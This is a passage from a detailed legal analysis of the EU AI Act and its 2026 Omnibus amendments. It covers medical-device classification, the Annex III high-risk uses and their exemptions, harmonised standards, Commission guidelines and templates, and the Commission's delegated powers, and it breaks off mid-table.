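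The AI Act does not require a separate procedure, though the point about clinical context is a good one. Under Article 43(3), one assessment covers both laws, and Team-NB confirms that this was already so before the Omnibus. The industry's argument about capacity is stronger. Team-NB warns that keeping devices in Section A may force notified bodies to obtain a new designation under the AI Act, which could delay assessments. Moving devices to Section B would not entirely remove this problem, since Olbrechts accepts that not all notified bodies have the necessary AI expertise and supports special designation criteria.

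**The case for staying in Section A.** Two days before Parliament's vote, three university researchers warned in *Medical AI at Risk*, a paper from the health advocacy organisation Health Action International, that medical devices moved to Section B would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful duties. Their main objection was that protection would depend on future delegated acts and standards, while hospitals are already using medical AI. They also argued that device law does not adequately address biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients.

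The researchers are also concerned about hospitals, where many mistakes happen because a doctor relies too much on a system or uses it for the wrong patients. The AI Act requires deployers to oversee and monitor these systems, but device law deals mainly with manufacturers. The researchers also deny that the move would simplify anything, because each sector would have to recreate the same safeguards in its own rules.

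CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants the current regime for medical devices to continue and points out that Article 8(2) already lets manufacturers combine their paperwork. *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recommends keeping devices in Section A.

Olbrechts shares the worry about timing and proposes that the Commission quickly write specific AI requirements into Annex I of the device regulations, with clear dates. On this view, Section B changes where the requirements are and who assesses them, but does not weaken them.

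That depends on the Commission adopting the requirements. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) finds that the December 2025 proposal would allow the Commission to do so. If it did not, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to devices. No draft act existed in January 2026. The firm thought that removing the requirements might be great news for manufacturers, since the AI Act arguably adds little to product safety. Olbrechts, by contrast, gave an assurance that the safeguards would remain intact.

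The machinery rules show how the legislators could answer much of the objection about timing. The legislators could oblige the Commission to act, set a date and require protection consistent with the AI Act. They could also keep devices in Section A until the new requirements apply, which would avoid the risk that machinery makers now face. Moving devices to Section B on those terms would be far easier to defend than the Commission's proposal.

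Olbrechts wants Annex I of the device regulations to reflect Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's high-risk chapter, and Section 3 includes deployers' duties. But that annex sets requirements for devices, so a duty on deployers such as hospitals to train staff or monitor results would need a separate provision. National health law may already impose such duties, though they will differ between countries. This gap is the strongest reason to keep devices in Section A unless the reform expressly covers deployers.

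### Where the medical device reform stands

After the Omnibus deal, Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the device reform to become the main forum for this dispute. The member states were already interested in the move. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June, records that several supported a single framework for AI devices and some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. It also records doubts about several of the reform's other new powers for the Commission to change requirements by delegated act. These doubts could make negotiations harder because the Section B approach relies on such powers.

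Parliament's public health committee and the member states both settled their versions in December 2026. On 3 December, the day of the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports that the member states' version is a compromise from the Irish presidency of the Council. TÜV-Verband's complaint about that version's AI safety requirements suggests that the member states also favour reducing the AI Act's role somewhat.

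As of June, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. It must then agree a final text with the Council, so the reform could still change considerably. Until a new law takes effect, medical devices remain in Section A, and their makers should prepare to comply with the AI Act directly from August 2028. Most of that work is likely to remain useful if devices move to Section B, since any AI requirements in device law would probably draw on the same articles of the AI Act.

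## Classifying stand-alone systems: Annex III and the other laws it relies on

Software that screens job applicants or prices life insurance can do serious harm even when it is not part of a regulated product. Article 6(2) covers such stand-alone systems through the list of uses in Annex III.

### Listed uses within eight areas

Annex III has eight areas and 25 use cases, if the entry on critical infrastructure counts as one. To fall under the annex, a system has to match one of these use cases, and use by a school, an employer or a court is not enough. The table, based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* and the European Commission's draft guidelines, compares one listed use in each area with a use that no entry covers.

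| Area | A listed use | A use outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Searching a crowd for faces in a database | Unlocking a phone with its owner's face |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without controlling anything |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Scoring exams | Drawing up a school timetable |
| 4. Employment | Filtering job applications | Running the payroll |
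| 5. Essential services and benefits | Pricing life or health insurance for individuals | Pricing car insurance |
| 6. Law enforcement | Assessing for the police how reliable evidence is | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Checking that a passport is genuine |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge research and interpret the law | Removing names from published judgments |

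Providers have to read the entries closely. Most of the law enforcement entries cover systems for the police and for others who act on their behalf. The Commission considers that an accounting firm acts on its own behalf when it looks for money laundering because the law requires it to. If the police asked the firm to help with a particular case, it could be acting on their behalf.

The list in Annex III is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it by delegated act. If a stand-alone system resembles a listed use but does not match it, its provider has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, however risky the system may be.

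### Intended purpose and general-purpose tools

Whether a system matches a use listed in Annex III depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it. Human involvement does not change that purpose. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a note from the law firm DLA Piper, Angene (2026) warns employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even if a person makes the final choice.

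General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because they can perform almost any task listed in Annex III, including ranking CVs. Under the European Commission's draft, an assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the product.

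This reading goes further than the Act's text, because Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends and deals separately with misuse the provider can reasonably foresee. The draft partly merges the two by giving weight to whether a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable. A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk class should exclude Annex III uses clearly and in all its materials. Under Article 25(2), as the Omnibus amended it, clearly excluding these uses also means the provider does not have to hand over documentation to a customer that converts the system to such a use.

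A customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties in place of the supplier under Article 25(1). An HR department does this if it breaches the supplier's terms by setting up a general assistant to rank applicants. Many employers are probably unaware of this.

### The four conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption

A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) gives four conditions, and one is enough:

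- **A narrow procedural task.** The system might convert documents to a common format, detect duplicates or sort university applications by the level of course.
- **Improving the result of a completed human activity.** It might polish the language of a finished report or flag contradictions in it, but it must not produce a materially different result.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** It might show that a teacher has marked one class unusually harshly. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
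- **A preparatory task.** It might index files, or find the legal provisions that an official needs to decide a benefit claim.

The exemption applies only to Annex III systems. The maker of an AI safety component in a lift cannot use it, even if the component does something very simple.

The draft treats the conditions as the whole test and does not require a separate assessment of the remaining risk. It balances this by reading each condition narrowly. For example, labelling documents as more or less useful does not count as a procedural task, because it involves judging their content. A system that makes a recommendation about a particular case, or evaluates it, goes beyond preparation.

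Providers also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The Commission would assess modules together if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work in linked steps.

### Profiling always excludes the exemption

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Because AI processing is always automated, the provider only has to check whether the system uses personal data and whether it evaluates the person.

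Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. A customs system that assesses the risk of consignments from their route and container number does not do profiling either, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

The people profiled may not be the people the decision concerns. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for departures from an employer's usual hiring decisions. It could qualify as detecting decision patterns, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That is profiling, so the tool is high-risk even if it never assesses an applicant.

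This rule makes the exemption much less useful in employment, credit and policing, where organisations often buy systems to evaluate individuals. The exemption is most useful for software that handles documents.

### Documenting and registering an exempt system

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and its customers then have no high-risk duties either. But Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and to register the system in the EU database. Under the draft, the assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain which Annex III use it matches, identify the condition that applies and why, and show that the system does not profile anyone.

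The Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it and shortened the form in Annex VIII. The provider no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the member states where the system is available. It must still enter its own details, the system's name, purpose and market status, and the exemption condition it relies on.

Recital 22 of the European Union's Omnibus presents this as a more proportionate burden, but it saves providers only a little, since they must still write down their reasons. The loss to the public is larger, because an employer or journalist who looks up a recruitment tool can see that its provider claims a "narrow procedural task", but not why. National authorities can demand the full assessment, while a customer must ask the provider for it, preferably before signing the contract. Entries for law enforcement, migration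 and border control go into a section of the database that the public cannot see.

If an authority disagrees with the provider, it can order the provider to bring the system into line with the high-risk rules. It can also impose a fine if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

### Example: reformatting applications and ranking applicants

A software company sells two tools to employers. One copies the contents of each CV into a standard template. The other uses the CVs to rank applicants by how well they suit the job.

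| | Reformatting tool | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a listed use? | Probably, because it processes applications for recruitment | Yes, because it analyses applications and evaluates candidates |
| Does it meet an exemption condition? | Yes, it performs a narrow procedural task | No, a ranking is an evaluation of each case |
| Does it profile people? | No, it moves information without judging it | Yes, it predicts how well each person would do the job |
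| Result | Not high-risk; the company documents its assessment and registers the tool | High-risk |

The company could argue that it does not have to register the tool because reformatting is not a listed use, but this would be risky because the law firm Cuatrecasas describes the draft's approach to employment as broad and functional. Registering the tool would be a small burden compared with that risk.

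The company could lose the exemption through a small update. The reformatting tool could still flag incomplete forms for return to the applicant, because the draft treats this as procedural. But highlighting "relevant" experience would involve a judgement about the applications, and giving each candidate a percentage score would be profiling. The company should therefore repeat its assessment whenever it adds a feature.

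If the tools are sold together and the template feeds the ranking, the two are likely to count as one high-risk system, although the reformatting tool would be exempt by itself.

Even simple reformatting can affect who gets a job. A reformatting tool that regularly fails to recognise foreign degrees will make some applicants look less qualified than they are. The draft would exempt this tool because of the type of task it performs, but once the fault is known, the provider would find it hard to argue that the tool does not influence decisions. The provider should test for such errors and record the results in its assessment.

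### Critical infrastructure

Annex III covers AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 3(62) of the AI Act takes the meaning of "critical" from Directive (EU) 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450 then lists the essential services in each sector.

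The Commission's draft would further limit high-risk systems to those used by organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical entities. The same pressure-monitoring system could then be high-risk at one water company but not at its neighbour, and a member state could change the system's classification by revising its list of critical entities. A supplier may not know which customers are on the list, because that information can be confidential. Under the draft, suppliers can choose to comply anyway, or customers can demand compliance in their contracts without giving the reason.

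The text of the law only modestly supports this reading. The directive defines critical infrastructure as whatever is necessary to provide an essential service, regardless of who operates it. The Commission's reading spares small utilities a heavy burden, but a court could find that it leaves out infrastructure the legislators meant to cover.

The draft also focuses on components that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, such as AI that controls the fire alarms in a data centre, and excludes systems that only optimise performance or provide cybersecurity. But the Commission published the draft before the Omnibus became law, and the new rule on dangerous failures in Article 6(1b) applies throughout the Act. Software that balances a heating network only to save money could therefore qualify as a safety component if a fault might injure someone.

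The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December.

### Fraud detection and other exceptions

Some entries in Annex III contain exceptions. The entry on credit scoring excludes AI that detects financial fraud, such as a bank's system for spotting stolen cards. Recital 58 describes the exception more narrowly, as covering systems "provided for by Union law" to detect fraud in financial services. EU payments law requires banks to monitor transactions for fraud, so ordinary card monitoring qualifies under either wording. A lender with a fraud tool that no EU law provides for can rely on the annex, because its wording is binding, but should expect questions.

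The exception for fraud detection applies only to the credit entry. An AI system that a benefits office uses to decide whose payments to stop or reclaim still falls under the separate entry on public benefits, even if the office calls it fraud detection.

Recital 58 also excludes models that banks and insurers use to calculate how much capital they must hold. But under Article 144 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that calculates its capital from its own credit ratings must also use those ratings in approving loans. A model that rates individual borrowers for both purposes would have a use listed in Annex III, despite the recital's exclusion for capital calculations.

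### A high-risk system may still be unlawful

Annex III covers systems in biometrics, law enforcement and migration only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". The annex does not itself permit any use, so a police force that wants to use AI to assess evidence still needs a basis in national law. Whether that basis exists may vary by country, but the duties attached to the high-risk class are the same everywhere.

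A system that falls under an exception to a ban in Article 5 is usually high-risk. For example, live facial recognition that police may lawfully use must meet the high-risk requirements as well as the conditions in Article 5.

The same principle holds in the areas without this wording. Suppose a food delivery platform uses AI to monitor its couriers and automatically suspend the accounts of those who perform badly. The system is high-risk under the employment entry. Even if it met every requirement in Articles 8 to 15, including those on data and documentation, the automatic suspensions would be illegal under national laws that implement the Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, which requires a human to decide on suspensions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive.

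### When another law counts towards an AI Act duty

Other laws can affect a provider's or deployer's duties in three ways. Compliance with another law may replace a duty in the AI Act, or work done under that law may help to meet the duty. Often the other law adds a separate duty.

| Effect | Other law | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces | Financial governance rules (AI Act Arts. 17(4) and 26(5)) | Following them counts as meeting most of the quality management duty and the deployer's monitoring duty |
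| Replaces | Equivalent incident reporting rules (Art. 73(9)) | The provider of an Annex III system reports only breaches of fundamental rights law under the AI Act |
| Helps to meet | Financial record-keeping rules (Arts. 18(3), 19(2) and 26(6)) | Technical documentation and logs go into the records the institution already keeps |
| Helps to meet | Data protection impact assessment (Art. 27(4)) | The deployer reuses relevant parts in its fundamental rights assessment |
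| Adds | GDPR Article 22 | Limits on decisions based solely on automated processing |
| Adds | Equality law | Liability if the system's use leads to discrimination |

A duty ceases to apply only if the AI Act provides for it. The Commission's new power in Article 2(13) to limit duplicate duties covers only product-related systems under Article 6(1), not stand-alone ones. The maker of a recruitment tool therefore cannot argue that complying with the GDPR makes the data requirements in Article 10 unnecessary.

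### Banks and insurers

Financial institutions receive the most generous treatment because EU law already regulates how they govern themselves. Article 17(4) of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) lets an institution that develops a high-risk system rely on its existing governance for most of the quality management system. The institution must still meet the AI Act's requirements for risk management, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents. Articles 9 to 15 still apply to the system, so a bank must also address bias in its training data.

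These provisions depend on who the provider is. A software company that sells risk models to insurers is not normally a financial institution, so it needs a full quality management system, even if an insurer that built the same model would not need one.

Under Article 26(5), a financial institution that deploys a high-risk system is treated as meeting its duty to monitor the system if it follows its financial governance rules. The provision is not limited to financial uses, so read literally, it also covers a bank's recruitment software. Supervisors may resist that result, because rules written for financial risk may do little to reveal unfair hiring.

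Article 74(6) makes the national financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for high-risk AI that an institution uses in direct connection with its financial services. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. A bank's recruitment software is outside this rule, so a bank may answer to two authorities for different systems. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model, but it left systems from financial institutions that fall under Article 74(6) with the national authority.

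The arrangement makes sense for insurers because they deal with one supervisor they already know. Financial supervisors know how to examine statistical models, but many have less experience assessing discrimination and will need help from equality and data protection bodies. Some supervisors are already preparing. For example, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, presents the Commission's classification guidelines to the public in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

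The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law. Its findings, published in November 2025, identified no significant contradictions, but the EBA expected banks to need some work to integrate the two sets of rules. It saw no immediate need for new EBA guidelines and planned to promote cooperation between financial supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act. The Omnibus has since given banks more time for this work. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that the delay does not extend to the chatbot transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026.

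The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority has concentrated on AI that Annex III leaves out. Its August 2025 opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk, such as AI for car insurance or claims handling. The authority asks national supervisors to look for sound data, fair treatment of customers, proper records and human oversight, in proportion to the risk. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act cover many of the same subjects, so a car insurer whose AI is not high-risk may still have to do some of the same work.

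### Reusing a data protection impact assessment

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those who use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. A city council that buys the ranking tool for job applicants must therefore carry out an assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

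Both the council and the private employer will probably need a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, because the tool evaluates people systematically and can affect their careers. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires them, as deployers, to use the information in the provider's instructions for this assessment.

The council can then reuse much of that work. Article 27(4) previously said only that the fundamental rights assessment should "complement" the data protection one. The Omnibus clarified that the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them. The AI Office must also design its template to allow this.

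The description of the tool, the people affected and many of the risks should carry over from the data protection assessment. The council will probably have to add how often it will use the tool, who will oversee it, and how it will handle complaints. It should also check for harms that do not come from the use of personal data, such as an online form that applicants with disabilities cannot complete. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, even if most of the text comes from the earlier assessment.

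## Standards, guidelines and templates that fill in the requirements

A company that knows its system is high-risk still has to work out how well the system must perform. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life. Suppose a company's software marks suspected tumours on CT scans, and 10 in every 1,000 scans show a tumour. A program that never marked anything would be right about the other 990, so it would be 99% accurate but miss every tumour. The company therefore needs other measures, such as the share of tumours the software finds and the share of healthy scans it marks by mistake, although improving one often worsens the other.

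Article 15 does not specify which measures the company must use, what result is good enough, or how far results may differ between groups of patients. The company chooses its own test thresholds but has to fix them in advance. Standards and guidelines can narrow these choices, and templates can show how to record them.

### How a private standard gains legal effect

Harmonised standards come from three private organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For AI, the first two work through a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The European Commission described its own part in the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. A standard for the AI Act normally goes through these steps:

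1. The Commission sends the organisations a formal request.
2. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but do not draft or vote.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry.
4. CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the AI Act and the request.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal.

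A harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity under Article 40 only once its reference is published in the Official Journal of the EU. The presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers, so a standard on accuracy does not help a provider show that its human oversight is adequate. If Parliament or a member state later objects that a standard falls short, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

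A provider can still use its own methods or an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, but without the presumption.

### The standards available now

Only one AI Act standard, EN 18286, has completed all six steps. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Providers can therefore rely on it for the parts of Article 17 it covers.

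The table lists the main standards in the programme. Parliament's research service found in October 2026 that all except EN 18286 were still in development.

| Standard | Subject | Main AI Act article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Reference published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft; enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
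| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logs, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft; enquiry began in May 2026 |

The maker of the tumour software is waiting mainly for prEN 18229-2. That standard is unlikely to set a minimum detection rate, because it also has to cover exam scoring and credit checks. It is more likely to explain how to choose, test and report suitable measures. The company will still have to justify its figures with clinical evidence.

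The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they took an exceptional step to save time, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They can publish a draft without the final vote if its enquiry has a positive result. They then deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version, so a first edition may contain faults reviewers have already pointed out.

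Publication dates for the standards remain uncertain. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard, but the Commission must still review the text after that. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. According to Paul, Weiss, those dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

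### Joint standards for the AI Act and product law

A lift manufacturer that follows one set of standards for the lift and another for its AI could find that they require different tests or documents for the same risk. The Omnibus therefore amended Article 40(2) to require the Commission to ask the standards organisations, "without undue delay", for material that helps companies comply with the AI Act and the acts in Annex I together.

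Under recital 21 of the European Union's Omnibus, the joint texts should build on harmonised standards that the Official Journal already lists under both laws. The Journal lists only one such standard for the AI Act, so most of this work will have to wait for the others. The Commission may also ask for documents other than harmonised standards, such as technical guides. These could help a manufacturer organise its work, but they would not give it a presumption of conformity.

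### Common specifications as a fallback

If the standards organisations do not deliver the standards, Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself by adopting common specifications through an implementing act, provided two conditions are met.

First, the Commission's request must have failed in one of four ways: no organisation accepted it, the standards are late, they do not match the request, or they do not adequately address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the requirement concerned, with none expected within a reasonable time.

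The missed deadlines meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet while drafts are moving through the enquiry, which may explain why the Commission does not appear to have adopted any specifications by early December 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case for adopting them if a draft failed its enquiry or made no progress during 2027. Specifications also take time to write, so the Commission would have to begin well before August 2028 for them to help product manufacturers.

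Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as standards, but under Article 41(5) a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, the Commission must repeal any common specifications that overlap with it.

### How much weight the Commission's guidelines carry

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the AI Act, including on the high-risk requirements, the bans and the definition of an AI system. The Omnibus added deployers' duties to the list. Unlike harmonised standards, guidelines give no presumption of conformity.

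The guidelines also do not bind national authorities. The Court of Justice held the same about a Commission competition notice in 2012, in a case involving the travel company Expedia. But in a 2005 judgment on a cartel of pipe manufacturers, the Court held that the Commission itself cannot depart from its own guidelines without good reasons, because it must treat companies equally. This could help companies whose systems the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. Article 99 requires member states to take guidelines into account when they write their rules on penalties.

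The Commission published guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the first bans began to apply. They contain legal explanations and practical examples, and some of their interpretations narrow the bans. For instance, Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions at work and doesn't mention biometric data. The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from such data, such as a face or a voice, so software that looks for anger in the wording of employees' emails falls outside it. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system supports this interpretation, but a court could still reject it.

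**High-risk classification.** Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed the deadline and published a draft on 19 May. The final text, due by the end of 2026, had not appeared by early December.

The final version will need changes to reflect the Omnibus. The delay does not suspend the classification rules, so a provider of an Annex III system should classify it now using the Act and the draft, then check the result against the final version.

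### From binding templates to guidance

Providers of high-risk systems must follow a written plan for monitoring how their systems perform after sale. The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to set a mandatory template for that plan by implementing act. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The plan itself remains compulsory, as part of the technical documentation.

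The reason given in Recital 41 is that the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers should be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. This makes sense for a plan that has to suit both a hospital scanner and a recruitment tool. However, providers have less certainty, since filling in the voluntary template does not guarantee that an authority will accept the result. Member states also lose their committee vote on the text. Instead, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which member states also sit.

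The Omnibus made a similar change for codes of practice, which are voluntary commitments on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate instead of approving it by implementing act. If it finds the labelling code inadequate, it can still adopt binding rules.

Some templates remain compulsory, so a company needs to check the article behind each one.

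| Template | For whom | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring plan (Art. 72(3)) | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
| Simplified technical documentation (Art. 11(1)) | Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger | Only for those that choose the simplified route; notified bodies must accept it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Art. 27(5)) | Deployers that must carry out the assessment | Yes, once final |

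The third template is a draft. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and plans to turn the final version into an automated tool. A city council that intends to use software to rank job applicants can use the draft to prepare, but it will have to transfer its answers to the final form.

### Private bodies and fundamental rights

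A standard on bias may have to address how much worse a recruitment tool can perform for women than for men. Critics object that this is a question about equality, which private organisations should not settle without public scrutiny. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory raised this objection with the Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wants the public to know who employs the experts and to see the minutes of their meetings. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) confirms that all ongoing projects are confidential.

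The group relies on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In the first, from 2016, the Irish building firm James Elliott Construction had sued a supplier over stone that damaged a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body writes it and companies need not follow it. It based this partly on the Commission's role in requesting standards, monitoring the work on them and publishing their references.

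The second judgment, from March 2024, concerned whether people must pay to read standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free copies of four standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of CEN, which earns money from its copyright. The Court annulled the refusal because people have an overriding interest in seeing standards that form part of EU law.

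Standards organisations can still sell their texts, and iTeh Standards offers EN 18286 as a paid document. A small company may need several standards, plus others that they refer to. The 2024 judgment allows it to ask the Commission for a copy instead, under the EU's rules on access to documents. The court's reasoning should cover EN 18286 now that the Official Journal lists it. Whether it also covers drafts, while outsiders could still influence their content, is much less clear.

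The Commission replies that it has enough control over the process. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21, about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and it checks every standard before publishing a reference. Consumer and worker representatives also take part. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), experts from the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. No standard can lower the protection that the Act requires.

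These safeguards are real but limited. The Commission accepts that it must check whether a standard meets the Act's requirements, but considers that it may not interfere in the technical content. Some questions, such as what difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable, concern both the Act's requirements and the technical content. Standards are also not entirely voluntary in practice, because some manufacturers can avoid a notified body only by following them.

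There is even less reason to keep secret who takes part. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them, so it depends largely on what CEN and CENELEC tell it about the balance of interests in the committee. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), called on the Commission to make the process more open. One simple response would be to require a public list of affiliations in the progress reports that CEN and CENELEC already have to send every six months.

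## Which annexes the Commission can amend, by what procedure and within what limits

The Commission can amend nine of the AI Act's fourteen annexes, and parts of three articles, by delegated act. Article 97 lists every provision that gives it this power. Changing any other part of the Act requires legislation by Parliament and the Council.

The original list had twelve powers. The AI Omnibus added two more, in Articles 2(13) and 30(2). Some online copies, such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 97*, appear to contain two different lists because the old wording of each amended paragraph directly follows the new wording.

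### The fourteen powers

Recital 173, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97 Exercise of the Delegation* reproduces, describes each original power in a phrase. The conditions for using them are in the articles that confer them. The last four rows of the table concern general-purpose models.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition | Text that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 2(13) | Limit provider duties for high-risk AI in Section A products | The product law protects people at least as well, and overall protection does not fall | None; a separate act supplements the AI Act |
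| Art. 6(6) | Add or modify a condition that exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk class | Concrete and reliable evidence that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk | Article 6(3) |
| Art. 6(7) | Delete such a condition | Concrete and reliable evidence that this is necessary to maintain protection | Article 6(3) |
| Art. 7(1) | Add or modify a high-risk use | The use is in one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed | Annex III |
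| Art. 7(3) | Remove a high-risk use | The use no longer poses a significant risk, and overall protection does not fall | Annex III |
| Art. 11(3) | Update the contents of the technical documentation | Technical progress makes it necessary | Annex IV |
| Art. 30(2) | Add, withdraw or move codes for the types of AI that notified bodies assess | Technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence | Annex XIV |
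| Art. 43(5) | Update the two conformity assessment procedures | Technical progress | Annexes VI and VII |
| Art. 43(6) | Require outside assessment for systems in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III | The Commission must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity | Article 43(1) and (2) |
| Art. 47(5) | Update the contents of the declaration of conformity | Technical progress makes it necessary | Annex V |
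| Art. 51(3) | Change the thresholds for classifying a model as having systemic risk, including the one for computing power | The thresholds must reflect the state of the art | Article 51(1) and (2) |
| Art. 52(4) | Specify and update the criteria for designating such a model | None beyond the general limits | Annex XIII |
| Art. 53(5) | Set methods for measuring, for example, a model's energy use | The results must be comparable and verifiable | None; a separate act supplements the AI Act |
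| Art. 53(6) | Update what model providers must document and pass on | Technological developments | Annexes XI and XII |

Eight of the powers let the Commission amend annexes, and four let it amend articles. The other two, in Articles 2(13) and 53(5), let it adopt separate acts that do not change the AI Act's text, so even an up-to-date copy of the Act will not show their effect.

The Commission can usually choose whether to act. However, Article 2(13) sets a deadline of 2 August 2027, and Article 6(7) requires the Commission to delete an exemption condition once there is concrete and reliable evidence that the deletion is needed to protect people.

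Several of the powers are fairly minor, such as adding a line to the declaration of conformity. Article 43(6) is much more important. Makers of recruitment tools and exam-scoring software currently assess their own systems. The Commission could use Article 43(6) to require them to go to a notified body instead, a change that would add cost and delay for most of the stand-alone systems in Annex III. It has good reason to wait, since it must consider the capacity of notified bodies and member states are behind in designating them.

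Under Article 6(6), the Commission could add a broad exemption condition that takes many systems out of the high-risk class at once. Article 6(8) therefore forbids any change to the conditions that would reduce the overall level of protection.

### What only a new law can change

Article 97 does not cover five of the annexes, the bans or the area headings of Annex III. Parliament and the Council would have to amend these themselves, and the table gives an example of a change to each.

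| Part of the AI Act | A change that needs a new law |
|---|---|
| Article 5 | Banning another AI practice |
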